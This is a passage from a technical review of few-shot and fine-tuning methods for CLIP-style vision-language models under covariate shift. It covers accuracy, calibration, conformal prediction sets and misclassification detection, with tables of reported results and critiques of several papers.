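For example, suppose the true rule is $y=2x_1+2x_2$ and the pre-trained feature is $x_1+x_2$, so the correct final layer is $v=2$. The only training example is $x=(1,0)$ with $y=2$. A linear probe keeps the feature fixed, learns $v=2$ and predicts correctly for every input. Fine-tuning from $v=0$ changes both $v$ and the feature's weight $b$ on $x_1$. With very small steps, $v^2-b^2$ keeps its initial value of −1. Training stops when $vb=2$, which gives $b\approx1.60$ and $v\approx1.25$. The fine-tuned model fits the training example but predicts 1.25 instead of 2 for $x=(0,1)$.

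The remedy, which Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT, is to fit the final layer first and then fine-tune the whole model. In the example, the linear probe already has zero error, so fine-tuning changes nothing. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning can still improve them, but it changes them less because it starts from smaller errors.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the fine-tuned network's mean squared error on the target, $L$:

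$$\sqrt{L}\ge\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\varphi^2/\|w_*\|)}{(1+\|w_*\|)^2}-\epsilon\right).$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how much target inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, $k$ is the number of features, and $w_*$ contains the weights of the true rule. $\theta$ is the angle between the directions that the features use and the directions missing from the training data. The final layer starts with misalignment $\varphi$, and the pre-trained features have error $\epsilon$. The bound holds throughout training, so early stopping cannot remove it, but starting with a well-aligned final layer can, because the first term is zero when $\varphi=0$.

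However, the bound is informative only for nearly perfect features. With 512 features, $\|w_*\|=1$, and a final layer that starts at zero, the first term in the brackets is at most 0.011, so an $\epsilon$ of about 0.01 is enough to make the bound uninformative.

Experiments with real networks compared adaptation methods on ten shifts. On new data from the source, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%. On the shifted data, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%. LP-FT, which does linear probing and then fine-tuning, had the highest average on both, with 85.7% and 68.9%. In one experiment, networks learned to classify satellite images of North America and were then tested on images of Africa and Europe. Fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on North America (56.5% versus 49.1%) but less accurate on Africa and Europe (32.0% versus 36.6%), where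 LP-FT reached 36.8%. Fine-tuning beat linear probing under shift only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, two test sets built to closely resemble the originals.

The theory explains these results better than it explains the measured changes in features. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the source features by an average distance of 0.0188 and the shifted ones by 0.0167, a much smaller difference than the linear argument suggests. The success of LP-FT, which moved both sets of features less than a tenth as far, is stronger evidence for the theory. None of these experiments was few-shot, since the training sets had between 20,000 and over a million images. A smaller training set covers fewer directions in feature space, but it also makes a linear probe less reliable.

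### Averaging the old and new weights

CLIP's class texts already give it a reasonable final layer, but fine-tuning from this layer can still reduce accuracy under shift. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) found this in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They fine-tuned a large CLIP model on the whole ImageNet training set and tested it on five other sets, including sketches, renditions and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

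Their own method, WiSE-FT, averages every weight of the zero-shot model, $\theta_0$, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned one, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1.$$

| Model | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Linear classifier fitted, encoder frozen | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Encoder and classifier fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
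| WiSE-FT with $\alpha=0.5$ | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fitted classifiers gives higher accuracy than either classifier alone, both on ImageNet and under shift. For linear classifiers on frozen features, averaging the weights is equivalent to averaging the scores. When the two classifiers disagree, the average usually follows the one with the larger gap between its top two scores. The fitted classifier has larger gaps on ImageNet and the zero-shot classifier has larger gaps under shift, so the average tends to follow the more accurate classifier in each case.

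No such identity holds for a deep network. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives a model no more accurate than random guessing. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that averaging works here because the fine-tuned weights stay in a region connected to the zero-shot weights by a path of low-error models, though they leave the exact explanation open. Averaging also raised the mean accuracy of BASIC-L, another image-text model, on the shifted sets by over 7 points compared with fine-tuning alone.

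Source accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy under shift. Two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. A user who picks the learning rate on held-out source images could easily choose the worse one. Averaging with $\alpha=0.5$ removes much of this risk, because it worked well across many settings without any labelled target images.

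### Sixteen photographs per class, tested on sketches

*A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) provides the clearest few-shot test of the gap between sample and target. It fitted several methods to 16 labelled ImageNet photographs per class and tested them on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. It used no separate validation images and fixed each method's settings in advance.

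Their own method, CLAP, is a linear probe that starts from the class-text embeddings and penalises movement away from them. The strength of the penalty for each class depends on how well zero-shot CLIP classifies that class's labelled images. In the table, "shifted" is the mean over the four shifted sets.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, shifted | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, shifted |
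|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 60.4% | 40.6% | 68.7% | 57.2% |
| Linear probe from random weights | 52.2% | 24.6% | 63.0% | 40.4% |
| Linear probe from class texts | 61.0% | 36.6% | 69.7% | 53.7% |
| CLIP-Adapter | 59.0% | 31.2% | 68.5% | 50.7% |
| Tip-Adapter | 57.8% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 41.6% |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 62.3% | 41.4% | 51.7% | 35.6% |
| CLAP | 65.0% | 42.9% | 73.4% | 60.0% |

Reliance on attributes that happen to separate the labelled photographs can explain why both linear probes lose accuracy under shift, but feature distortion cannot, because the probes keep CLIP's features frozen. With ViT-B/16, the probe that starts from random weights loses 5.8 points on ImageNet and 16.8 points under shift compared with zero-shot CLIP. The probe that starts from the class texts gains one point on ImageNet but still loses 3.5 points under shift. CLAP adds a penalty that keeps the probe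 closer to the class texts, and it beats zero-shot CLIP both on ImageNet and under shift.

Few-shot adaptation reduces accuracy most on kinds of images that are missing from the training sample. With ResNet-50, CLIP-Adapter's accuracy is 3 points below zero-shot CLIP's on the re-collected photographs of ImageNet-V2, but on sketches it is 14.6%, compared with 33.3% for zero-shot CLIP.

The two versions of Tip-Adapter have a different problem. With ViT-B/16, the training-free version loses about 15 points on ImageNet and about 16 under shift, so the shift adds very little to the loss. The fixed settings are probably the cause. For the same encoder and number of shots, Farina and colleagues report 73.4% ImageNet accuracy for Tip-Adapter-F, compared with 51.7% here. Tip-Adapter's published code searches for $\alpha$ between 1.17 and 7 on ImageNet and between 10 and 50 on the flower dataset, and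 it runs the ImageNet search on the test images. A user with only 16 labeled images per class cannot repeat that search.

Another comparison used ViT-B/16 and 32 labelled photographs per class for each method. The methods that fine-tune the encoder used 16 for training and the other 16 to decide when to stop, while the linear methods used all 32 for training.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of four shifted sets |
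|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.7% | 57.2% |
| Linear probe from random weights | 67.4% | 42.7% |
| Linear probe from class texts | 71.5% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 71.9% | 59.1% |
| LP-FT | 74.4% | 60.6% |
| WiSE-FT | 73.1% | 61.3% |
| CLAP | 74.4% | 60.6% |

Here fine-tuning beats linear probing under shift, the reverse of what Kumar and colleagues found with large training sets. It also beats zero-shot CLIP, although it fell well below zero-shot CLIP when trained on the full ImageNet training set. Small learning rates and early stopping probably kept the weights close to their starting values. The comparison is uneven because the numbers for the fine-tuning methods come from another paper, which may have trained its linear probes differently. Still, the large-sample results don't establish that a frozen encoder is safer for a user with few images.

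More labelled photographs do not always improve accuracy under shift. Going from 16 to 32 per class raised the text-initialised linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.8 points but lowered its mean accuracy on the shifted sets by 1.9. The same increase raised CLAP's accuracy by 1.0 points on ImageNet and its mean accuracy on the shifted sets by 0.6.

### Two phases of training

Training length also matters. Farina and colleagues adapted CLIP using 16 labelled images per class from only half the classes in a dataset. They tested LoRA and two methods that adjust only a small subset of CLIP's existing weights, and tracked accuracy on new images of all the classes during training. Accuracy first rose on both the labelled and unlabelled classes. After a certain point, it kept rising on the labelled classes but fell on the others. Ordinary overfitting does not explain this drop, because it would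 also have reduced accuracy on new images of the labelled classes.

Their method, 2SFS, is meant to switch at that point. It first adjusts the scales and offsets in the normalisation layers of both encoders. It then freezes them and trains a linear classifier for the labelled classes, starting from their text embeddings. For the other classes, it still uses the text encoder. The table gives mean accuracy over eleven datasets.

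| Method | Labelled classes | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | 71.7% |
| LoRA | 85.3% | 70.6% |
| 2SFS | 85.6% | 75.5% |

CoOp gains 13 points of accuracy on the classes with labels and loses 11 on the rest. CoCoOp, a later version of CoOp that makes the learned prompt depend on the image, avoids most of the loss. This test changes the classes, so its results cannot replace a test of covariate shift. They do show that adaptation can damage knowledge that the labelled images do not cover, even while accuracy improves on every test of the labelled classes.

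The turning point is hard to find in advance. Farina and colleagues chose to switch at 60% of the training steps based on ImageNet, and used that setting for every dataset. On EuroSAT, where only five classes had labels, this seems to have been too late. 2SFS reached only 67.1% accuracy on the other classes, while the best competing method reached 82.3%. Computing each step from one image instead of 32 improved the overall result considerably, which supports this explanation. But a user without labels for the other classes would have had no reason to try it.

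### When a few labels beat the zero-shot classifier

If the labelled images come from the target, only the gap from pre-training to target remains. Labels then usually help, but sometimes more than a few are needed. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* also compares methods at 1 to 16 shots on the eleven standard datasets, with fixed settings and the ResNet-50 encoder. The table shows results on seven of these datasets for the linear probe that starts from the class texts. The last column gives the smallest tested number of labelled images per class at which the probe beat zero-shot CLIP.

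| Dataset | Zero-shot | 1 shot | 16 shots | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 37.5% | 55.6% | 83.2% | 1 |
| Flowers | 65.9% | 79.6% | 95.8% | 1 |
| Aircraft | 17.2% | 20.3% | 34.8% | 1 |
| Cars | 55.7% | 55.2% | 75.5% | 2 |
| Pets | 82.9% | 78.0% | 86.3% | 8 |
| Food | 74.9% | 70.6% | 75.9% | 16 |
| ImageNet | 60.4% | 57.9% | 61.0% | 16 |

One image per class was enough on the other four datasets. A linear probe initialized with random weights needed eight shots to beat zero-shot CLIP on average across all eleven datasets. CLAP needed one shot on nine datasets, two on Food and four on ImageNet, so part of the harm from very small samples is avoidable.

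Low zero-shot accuracy alone does not predict that few-shot adaptation will help. Zero-shot CLIP is less accurate on ImageNet than on Flowers, yet training on one labeled image per class raises accuracy a lot on Flowers and lowers it on ImageNet. Variation within classes may matter. Photographs of the same flower species probably look more alike than photographs of the same dish, so a single photograph represents the species better.

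Food remains difficult for other methods. With 16 shots and ViT-B/16, Farina and colleagues report 84.2% accuracy on Food for both CoOp and LoRA, compared with 86.1% for zero-shot CLIP. Both methods also fall below zero-shot CLIP on Food with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, although CoOp raises that encoder's average accuracy over all eleven datasets by 12 points and LoRA raises it by 15.

Brahma and colleagues propose a way to estimate whether labels will help before any training. They measure how far apart the classes are in CLIP's embedding space, using the average distance $m_T$ between the class texts and the average distance $m_V$ between the mean image embeddings of the classes. They combine the two as

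$$\frac1{m_T}+\frac1{m_V}-2,$$

which is large when CLIP hardly separates the classes. The value is 0.15 for mini-ImageNet, 1.30 for EuroSAT and 1.85 for Omniglot, the same order as the gains from prompt learning in the earlier comparison of zero-shot CLIP with MaPLe.

Across nine datasets, the measure's correlation with zero-shot accuracy was −0.71. Three of the nine used placeholder class names, and for these the researchers set $m_T$ to 0.1 by hand. Across the other six, the measure's correlation was −0.94 with zero-shot accuracy and 0.77 with the gain from prompt learning. Six datasets are too few to establish a rule, and the measure does not show whether the image encoder contains the information that the task needs. The skin-lesion dataset scored 1.50, higher than EuroSAT, but gained much less from labels.

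PromptMargin builds on this idea and extends the prompt-learning method MaPLe in two ways. First, it creates altered copies of each labelled image by flipping, rotating and recolouring it, and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the class text. Second, it pushes the classes towards equal distances from each other. The tests covered fifteen datasets, ranging from medical images and drawings to ordinary photographs, with five classes per task. Mean accuracy rose from 69.0% with MaPLe to 72.0% with PromptMargin at one shot, and from 81.9% to 82.8% at five shots.

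Most of the gain seems to come from the altered copies, which raised one-shot accuracy on Omniglot from 77.8% to 85.5%. Equal spacing added another 1.5 points. On chest X-rays, PromptMargin reached only 21.5% at one shot and 23.9% at five, where guessing would give 20%. Better prompts and a few more labels don't help much if CLIP's features do not distinguish the classes.

Some of the missing information may be available in earlier layers of the image encoder. LE-GDA, the October 2026 method of Maniamfu and colleagues, builds a classifier from the final embedding and from several intermediate layers. In each layer it computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of every class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and gives an image with features $f$ the score

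$$g_c=f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c-\tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

LE-GDA adds a small constant variance in every direction to make $\Sigma$ invertible with so few images. With only one image per class, there is no variation within a class to measure, so it replaces $\Sigma$ with the identity matrix and picks the class with the nearest mean. The spread of the scores can differ between layers by a factor of more than 1,000, so LE-GDA rescales the scores for each image before averaging them across layers and adding the zero-shot scores.

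LE-GDA averaged 79.5% accuracy at 16 shots across eleven datasets and four CLIP encoders, compared with 78.0% for the same kind of classifier on the final embedding alone. The gain was 4.9 points on EuroSAT and 4.7 on Aircraft, while accuracy on Food and Pets fell slightly. This pattern fits the idea that captions rarely mention the details that distinguish land uses or aircraft models, so the final embedding, which CLIP trains to match captions, keeps fewer of them. Maniamfu and colleagues do not determine which property of the intermediate layers causes the gain.

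The improvement depends on the labelled validation images, which LE-GDA also uses to choose its layers. When the layers and other settings came from the other ten datasets instead, the average advantage shrank to 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and to 0.09 points without EuroSAT. The validation images come from the same dataset as the labelled sample, so the selection does not favour layers that would still work if the target data differed from that dataset. The researchers leave tests on shifted inputs to future work.

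## Why confidence scores fail under covariate shift

Suppose a land-use classifier receives two kinds of image, clear and hazy, and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8. It is right on 90% of clear images and 70% of hazy ones. If both kinds are equally common, 80% of its predictions are right and it is calibrated. If only 10% of the images are clear, its accuracy falls to $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.7=0.72$. The classifier is then overconfident by 8 points, although neither its predictions for given images nor $p(y\mid x)$ has changed. If 90% of the images were clear, it would be underconfident by 8 points.

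Below, "source" means the distribution of the labelled images used to measure or adjust confidence. For a CLIP user, this is usually the distribution of the adaptation sample.

### Calibration is an average over inputs

Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the classifier's prediction for image $x$ is right. Covariate shift leaves $a(x)$ unchanged. The accuracy of all predictions made at confidence $s$ is

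$$P(\text{correct}\mid s)=\int a(x)\,p(x\mid s)\,dx,$$

where $p(x\mid s)$ is the distribution of images that receive this confidence. It is the earlier formula for features that leave something out, with confidence as the feature and haze as the missing information.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves that the relation between confidence and accuracy carries over from source to target exactly when the average of $a(x)$ at each confidence level is the same in both distributions. Covariate shift can therefore leave calibration unchanged. In the paper's example, source and target inputs follow bell curves centred at −0.5 and 0.5. The model gives class 1 a probability of $1-0.25x^2$, while the true probability is $1-0.5|x|$ (both formulas make sense only between −2 and 2). The model gives 0.75 only at $x=-1$ and $x=1$. The true probability is 0.5 at both points,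 so the average over them is 0.5 whichever is more common.

Covariate shift can change a model's expected calibration error (ECE) even when its accuracy at each confidence level stays the same, because ECE also depends on how often each level occurs. If a model is 10 points overconfident at confidence 0.9 and calibrated at 0.6, its ECE is 5 points when both levels are equally common and 9 points when 90% of predictions are made at 0.9.

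A classifier stays calibrated under every covariate shift if its confidence for each image $x$ equals $a(x)$, which is 0.9 for clear images and 0.7 for hazy ones here. Ordinary calibration is a much weaker requirement, because overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others.

A user with only K labelled images per class would struggle to notice the problem. Distinguishing an accuracy of 0.72 from one of 0.80, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes about 300 labelled target images. ECE is even harder to measure on small samples. In a bin of 16 predictions with a true accuracy of 0.8, the measured accuracy differs from the true value by 8 percentage points on average, so a perfectly calibrated model can appear to have a large ECE.

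### Why a source temperature need not transfer

The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by a constant $T$ before the softmax. The user picks the $T$ that minimises the log loss on held-out labelled images. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it, without changing the predicted class.

With two classes, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a score difference of $\log 4\approx1.39$. For an equal mix of clear and hazy images, the best temperature is $T=1$. When 90% of the target images are hazy, the confidence should be 0.72, which corresponds to a difference of $\log(0.72/0.28)\approx0.94$ and requires $T\approx1.47$. Clear images alone would need $T\approx0.63$, and hazy images alone $T\approx1.64$. No single temperature can suit both groups, because they have the same scores.

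The images used to fit the temperature also have to be separate from those used to adapt the model. If the model classifies all the adaptation images correctly, lowering the temperature always reduces the log loss on them, so the fitted temperature approaches zero and confidence approaches 100%.

Dong and colleagues tested temperature scaling on three networks trained on ImageNet photographs and applied to sketches. It reduced average ECE only from 63.1 to 61.6 points, while a method that used labels for the sketches reduced it to 1.4. The networks' confidence could thus be calibrated for sketches, but the photographs did not provide the information needed to do so.

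### What few-shot tuning adds

Covariate shift affects any classifier, but tuning CLIP on a few images can distort its confidence further. Murugesan and colleagues (2024) found that adapted CLIP models are more overconfident than zero-shot CLIP, which they attribute to a larger gap between an image's highest and lowest class scores. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) draws on the overconfidence finding.

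In the earlier example with dog, cat and fox, CLIP gave "dog" a probability of 88%. If tuning doubles the differences between the three cosine similarities, that probability rises to 98%. Accuracy on the labelled classes may well rise enough to justify the higher confidence. On sketches, the same change can raise confidence without making the predictions more accurate. Rescaling each image's scores to the range they had in zero-shot CLIP would undo the effect without changing the predicted class.

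Prompt tuning also moves the text embeddings of classes that had no labelled images. Distance-Aware Calibration (DAC), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives each of these new classes a scaling factor based on how far its text embedding lies from those of the labelled classes. This addresses a change in the list of classes. If the classes stay the same but the images change from photographs to sketches, DAC cannot adjust for the change, because its scaling factors do not depend on the image.

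Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, use the image as well. Their method, SAC, runs both the tuned model and zero-shot CLIP on each image and measures how far the scores have moved. With $s_i$ and $s_i^0$ as the tuned and zero-shot scores for class $i$ of $C$, it computes

$$z=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}|s_i-s_i^0|,\qquad \gamma=1.1\,e^{-15z},$$

and multiplies the tuned scores by $\gamma$. Scores that have moved by more than about 0.006 on average get a factor below 1, which lowers confidence. At $z=0.02$, $\gamma$ is 0.81, and the 88% for "dog" would become 82%. An optional refinement, SAC-Plus, squares $\gamma$ when it is below 0.9 or above 1.

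The idea came from watching the prompt-learning method MaPLe train on photographs of cars. At first, accuracy rose quickly while $z$ stayed small and ECE fell. Accuracy on the labelled classes then levelled off, but the scores kept changing and ECE rose. On the other classes, accuracy eventually fell while $z$ and ECE continued to climb. Lv and colleagues call this evidence illustrative rather than causal. They also report positive mutual information between $z$ and ECE during training, meaning that knowing one helps predict the other. This adds little, because any two quantities that change steadily during training would show it.

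The table shows ECE in points for five prompt-learning methods with the ViT-B/16 encoder. The new-class columns are averages over eleven datasets. "New domain" means a different kind of image.

| Tuning method | New classes, uncorrected | DAC | Basic SAC | SAC-Plus | New domain, uncorrected | New domain, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp | 5.44 | 5.70 | 4.72 | 4.24 | 3.97 | 3.37 |
| KgCoOp | 3.98 | 4.11 | 3.97 | 3.85 | 4.49 | 2.96 |
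| MaPLe | 7.80 | 5.91 | 6.57 | 5.35 | 4.10 | 2.94 |
| ProGrad | 5.04 | 6.13 | 4.44 | 4.04 | 4.44 | 3.18 |
| PromptSRC | 4.29 | 4.55 | 4.71 | 3.47 | 4.10 | 3.89 |

SAC lowers average ECE in new domains from 4.22 to 3.27 points without using labels from those domains. The reduction is smaller, from 4.25 to 3.99, when models tuned on one dataset are applied to others. For new classes, much of the improvement comes from the refinement, since the basic version lowers average ECE only from 5.31 to 4.88. On the labelled classes, where there is no shift, ordinary temperature scaling does slightly better than SAC (3.00 versus 3.31).

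An ECE of about 4 points in new domains is small compared with the 63 points that Dong and colleagues measured on sketches. The studies differ in many ways, but CLIP's exposure to drawings in pre-training is a plausible reason for the gap. Lv and colleagues also left out CoOp, the earlier method with an ECE of 12.45 points, because of its low accuracy.

SAC can correct only what tuning has changed. If zero-shot CLIP was already overconfident on hazy images and tuning moved the scores of clear and hazy images equally, SAC gives both the same $\gamma$ and the overconfidence on hazy images remains.

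Newer methods build uncertainty into the classifier. *LiRA-CLIP*, which Khamisi, Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, models the features of each class with a heavy-tailed distribution, combines the result with CLIP's scores and needs no gradient-based training. They report 40% to 50% lower calibration error with very few labelled images. This figure alone doesn't show how well calibrated the probabilities remain when the inputs change.

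### Calibrating for the target

Importance weights can adapt a temperature to the target. The user weights the held-out losses, as in weighted cross-validation, and picks the $T$ that minimises their average. In the haze example, the weights are 0.2 for clear images and 1.8 for hazy ones. The weighted accuracy is $0.5\times0.2\times0.9+0.5\times1.8\times0.7=0.72$, which gives the correct temperature of 1.47. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, here from 160 images to about 98.

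TransCal (2020) belongs to this family and corrects for bias, but like other uses of importance weighting, it is unstable when the weights are large.

The expectation consistency loss (ECL), which Dong and colleagues propose, avoids importance weights. Instead it penalises violations of the condition they proved:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Q}\,\Big|\mathbb{E}_P[a(x)\mid s]-\mathbb{E}_Q[a(x)\mid s]\Big|.$$

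For each confidence level $s$ that occurs in the target, the loss compares the average of $a(x)$ in the source with that in the target. Because $a(x)$ is unknown, the method estimates it with an extra output layer, trained on labelled source images to predict whether the classifier is right. It then sorts source and target images into bins by confidence and trains the network to reduce both the difference between source and target in each bin and the ordinary classification loss. This requires unlabelled target images during training.

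The table shows average ECE in points. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Each kind of image served once as the target, with the other three as the source, and each of these splits used three networks. The last column gives the average ECE of three networks trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches.

| Method | PACS | ImageNet to sketches |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.5 | 63.1 |
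| Temperature scaling on the source | 22.1 | 61.6 |
| TransCal | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| PseudoCal | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| ECL | 5.7 | 13.1 |
| Calibration with target labels | 2.4 | 1.4 |

PseudoCal, a 2024 method, blends images to create artificial target data. It achieves most of ECL's improvement, so the condition that Dong and colleagues proved may matter less than using unlabelled target images well.

ECL's success is also hard to explain from the theory. The theorem applies to the true $a(x)$, but the extra layer learns an estimate of it from source images and could be just as overconfident on sketches as the classifier. There would then be no difference for the loss to correct. In the theory, the number of images needed to estimate the loss to within $\epsilon$ also grows as $B/\epsilon^2$ for $B$ bins. With 15 bins and an error of 0.05, that is 6,000 images, multiplied by an unspecified constant.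 None of the tests used CLIP or a few-shot sample.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be very inaccurate. If a network is overconfident throughout and has an ECE of 63 points, its accuracy is at most 37%. ECL changed accuracy by less than 2 points in the sketch experiments, so most predictions remained wrong, though their confidence matched accuracy more closely.

### Prediction sets and where exchangeability enters

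Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes that should contain the correct class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It requires $n$ labelled images held out from training. Each image gets a score that is high when the model assigns the correct class a low probability. The simplest score, LAC (least ambiguous classifier), is one minus that probability. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ in increasing order. The prediction set for a new image contains every class whose score is at most the threshold.

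With 19 labelled images and 90% coverage, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85, so the set includes every class with a probability of at least 15%. An image with 88% for dog, 12% for cat and under 1% for fox gets the set {dog}. An image with 41%, 34% and 25% gets all three classes.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 19 labelled images and the new one is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18. This holds for any classifier, even an inaccurate or badly calibrated one.

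Calibration still needs at least nine labelled images for 90% coverage and 99 for 99% coverage. With fewer, the prediction set has to include every class. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples, so the coverage a particular user gets varies. Its standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points with 19 images and 2.3 points with 160.

Covariate shift breaks exchangeability because the new image comes from a different distribution than the calibration images. If the prediction sets contain the right class for 98% of clear images and 82% of hazy ones, coverage is 90% for an equal mix but 83.6% when 90% of images are hazy.

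Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how importance weights restore the guarantee. Suppose someone sees all $n+1$ images without knowing which one came from the target. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the chance is proportional to its weight $w(x)$, so a hazy image is nine times as likely as a clear one in the example. The threshold therefore becomes the smallest $t$ for which

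$$\sum_{i:\,s_i\le t}w(x_i)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)+w(x_{n+1})\Big),$$

where $s_i$ is the score of labelled image $i$. With equal weights, this is the original rule.

At 90% coverage, no threshold satisfies the condition once the new image's weight exceeds one ninth of the labelled images' total weight, so the prediction set contains every class. This happens when the labelled images are photographs and the new one is a sketch, because the sketch's weight has no upper limit. The set then includes the correct class but is useless for classification. The coverage guarantee also assumes the true weights are known, while a K-shot user has only rough estimates.

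Fillioux and colleagues measured coverage without weights on eleven pre-trained vision models, aiming for 90% on ImageNet. For each shifted test set, they fitted a linear classifier to labelled images of the same kind but set the threshold using ordinary ImageNet images. They tested both LAC and APS (adaptive prediction sets), which computes its score by adding up the class probabilities from the most likely class down to the correct one. The table shows their results for CLIP.

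| Test images | LAC coverage | LAC set size | APS coverage | APS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90.0% | 3.0 | 90.1% | 9.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 87.7% | 2.9 | 86.4% | 6.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 87.7% | 3.2 | 90.0% | 13.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.3% | 3.4 | 93.0% | 11.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 64.8% | 6.8 | 91.2% | 39.4 |

APS keeps its coverage at 91.2% on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A by including 39 classes in each prediction set on average. When a model is unsure, its probabilities are spread out, and APS needs more classes to reach the threshold. This would not help with images on which the model is confidently wrong. RAPS, a variant that penalises large sets, covered only 62.4% of ImageNet-A. APS had the lowest coverage of the three methods on ImageNet-V2, so it is not always the safest choice. Even on ImageNet-A, its coverage was zero for at least one class.

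These results probably understate the problem for a CLIP user who has only labelled photographs, because the classifier tested here had already learned from labelled images in the target domain.

Few-shot adaptation makes prediction sets much smaller when there is no covariate shift. Across eleven datasets, CoOp with 16 shots reduced the average LAC set from 5.3 classes to 2.1. On shifted versions of ImageNet, the average LAC set hardly changed, going from 7.7 classes to 7.9. APS sets shrank from 19.2 classes to 16.4 under shift, but the average gap between each class's coverage and 90% stayed at 8.5 points. Fillioux and colleagues do not report overall coverage for this comparison, so it is unclear whether the smaller sets still contained the correct class 90% of the time.

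Prediction sets can grow even when calibration improves. A temperature of 1.1 lowered CLIP's ECE on ImageNet from 2.7 to 1.6 points but raised the average APS set size from 9.5 to 11.1 classes. The higher temperature moves probability to unlikely classes, so APS includes more of them.

### Detecting wrong predictions

In the haze example with an equal mix, the classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is always 0.8, so it can't help find mistakes. Misclassification detection tests whether right predictions get higher confidence than wrong ones. One measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The haze classifier's AUROC is 50%. Another measure is FPR95, the share of wrong predictions that pass a confidence threshold set so that 95% of right ones pass.

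Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*, train CLIP to detect misclassifications. Their method, FSMisD, takes random crops of each labelled image. The crop most similar to the class text is a normal training example. The least similar crop, often background or the edge of an object, stands in for an image that should get low confidence. Training pushes this crop's embedding away from the class texts and towards "negative" prompts, which contain learned vectors but no class name. An extra loss term keeps the negative prompts different from one another. At test time, the method uses only the class prompts and takes the highest class probability as its confidence.

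The table gives results in percent for 16 labelled ImageNet photographs per class with the ViT-B/16 encoder. Higher AUROC and lower FPR95 are better.

| Test images | AUROC, zero-shot | AUROC, CoOp | AUROC, FSMisD | FPR95, zero-shot | FPR95, CoOp | FPR95, FSMisD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.7 | 82.8 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 69.4 | 67.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 87.0 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 60.3 | 57.8 | 56.3 |
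| ImageNet-A | 72.5 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 70.3 | 75.7 | 74.4 |

FSMisD improves on CoOp by 0.1 to 0.3 points of AUROC and less than 2 points of FPR95. The large gain on ImageNet comes from prompt learning in general. That gain is hard to interpret because the zero-shot baseline separates right from wrong predictions less well on ImageNet than on either shifted set. On ImageNet-A, tuning improves AUROC but worsens FPR95 relative to zero-shot CLIP.

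Zeng and colleagues also report a gain on ImageNet-Sketch, but those results look wrong. They give the area under the risk-coverage curve, which tracks the error rate as the user accepts more predictions, and the amount by which that area exceeds the lowest possible. Subtracting the second from the first gives the lowest possible area, which depends only on the error rate $r$ and is about $r+(1-r)\log(1-r)$. For CoOp on sketches it is 0.0457, which implies an accuracy of about 71%, the same as on ordinary ImageNet. The LAION-trained CLIP model described earlier reached only 50% on sketches. CoOp's AUROC is also almost identical on both sets (82.9% and 82.8%), so the evaluation may have used ordinary ImageNet images by mistake.

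The same calculation gives FSMisD an accuracy of about 51% on ImageNet-A. A threshold that accepts 95% of its correct predictions would also accept 74% of the wrong ones, and only 57% of the accepted predictions would be correct. Setting even this threshold requires labelled target images. A user who sets it on source images cannot know what share of correct predictions it will accept after a shift.

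### Matching the measure to the decision

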